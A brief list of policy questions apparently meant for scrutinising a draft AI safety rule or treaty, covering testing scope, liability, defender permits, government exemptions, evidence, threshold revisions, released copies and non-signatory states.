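- Does the test include the tools and other models that users can attach, and does anyone repeat it after release?
- Who is responsible if nobody intended the harm?
- Can a defender do work that looks like an attack, at night and during an emergency, without asking for a new permit?
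- Which words would a government's lawyers use to exempt its own agencies?
- Who holds the evidence, and what unrelated secrets would they have to reveal?
- What is the cheapest change that would put a product just outside the rule, and would that change make anyone safer?
- Who can revise the numbers, how quickly, and which parts can they not touch?
- What happens to copies that are already public?
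- What can members do about a developer in a state that never signs?
- Which recent attack or accident would the draft have prevented, and at what point would it have stopped it?
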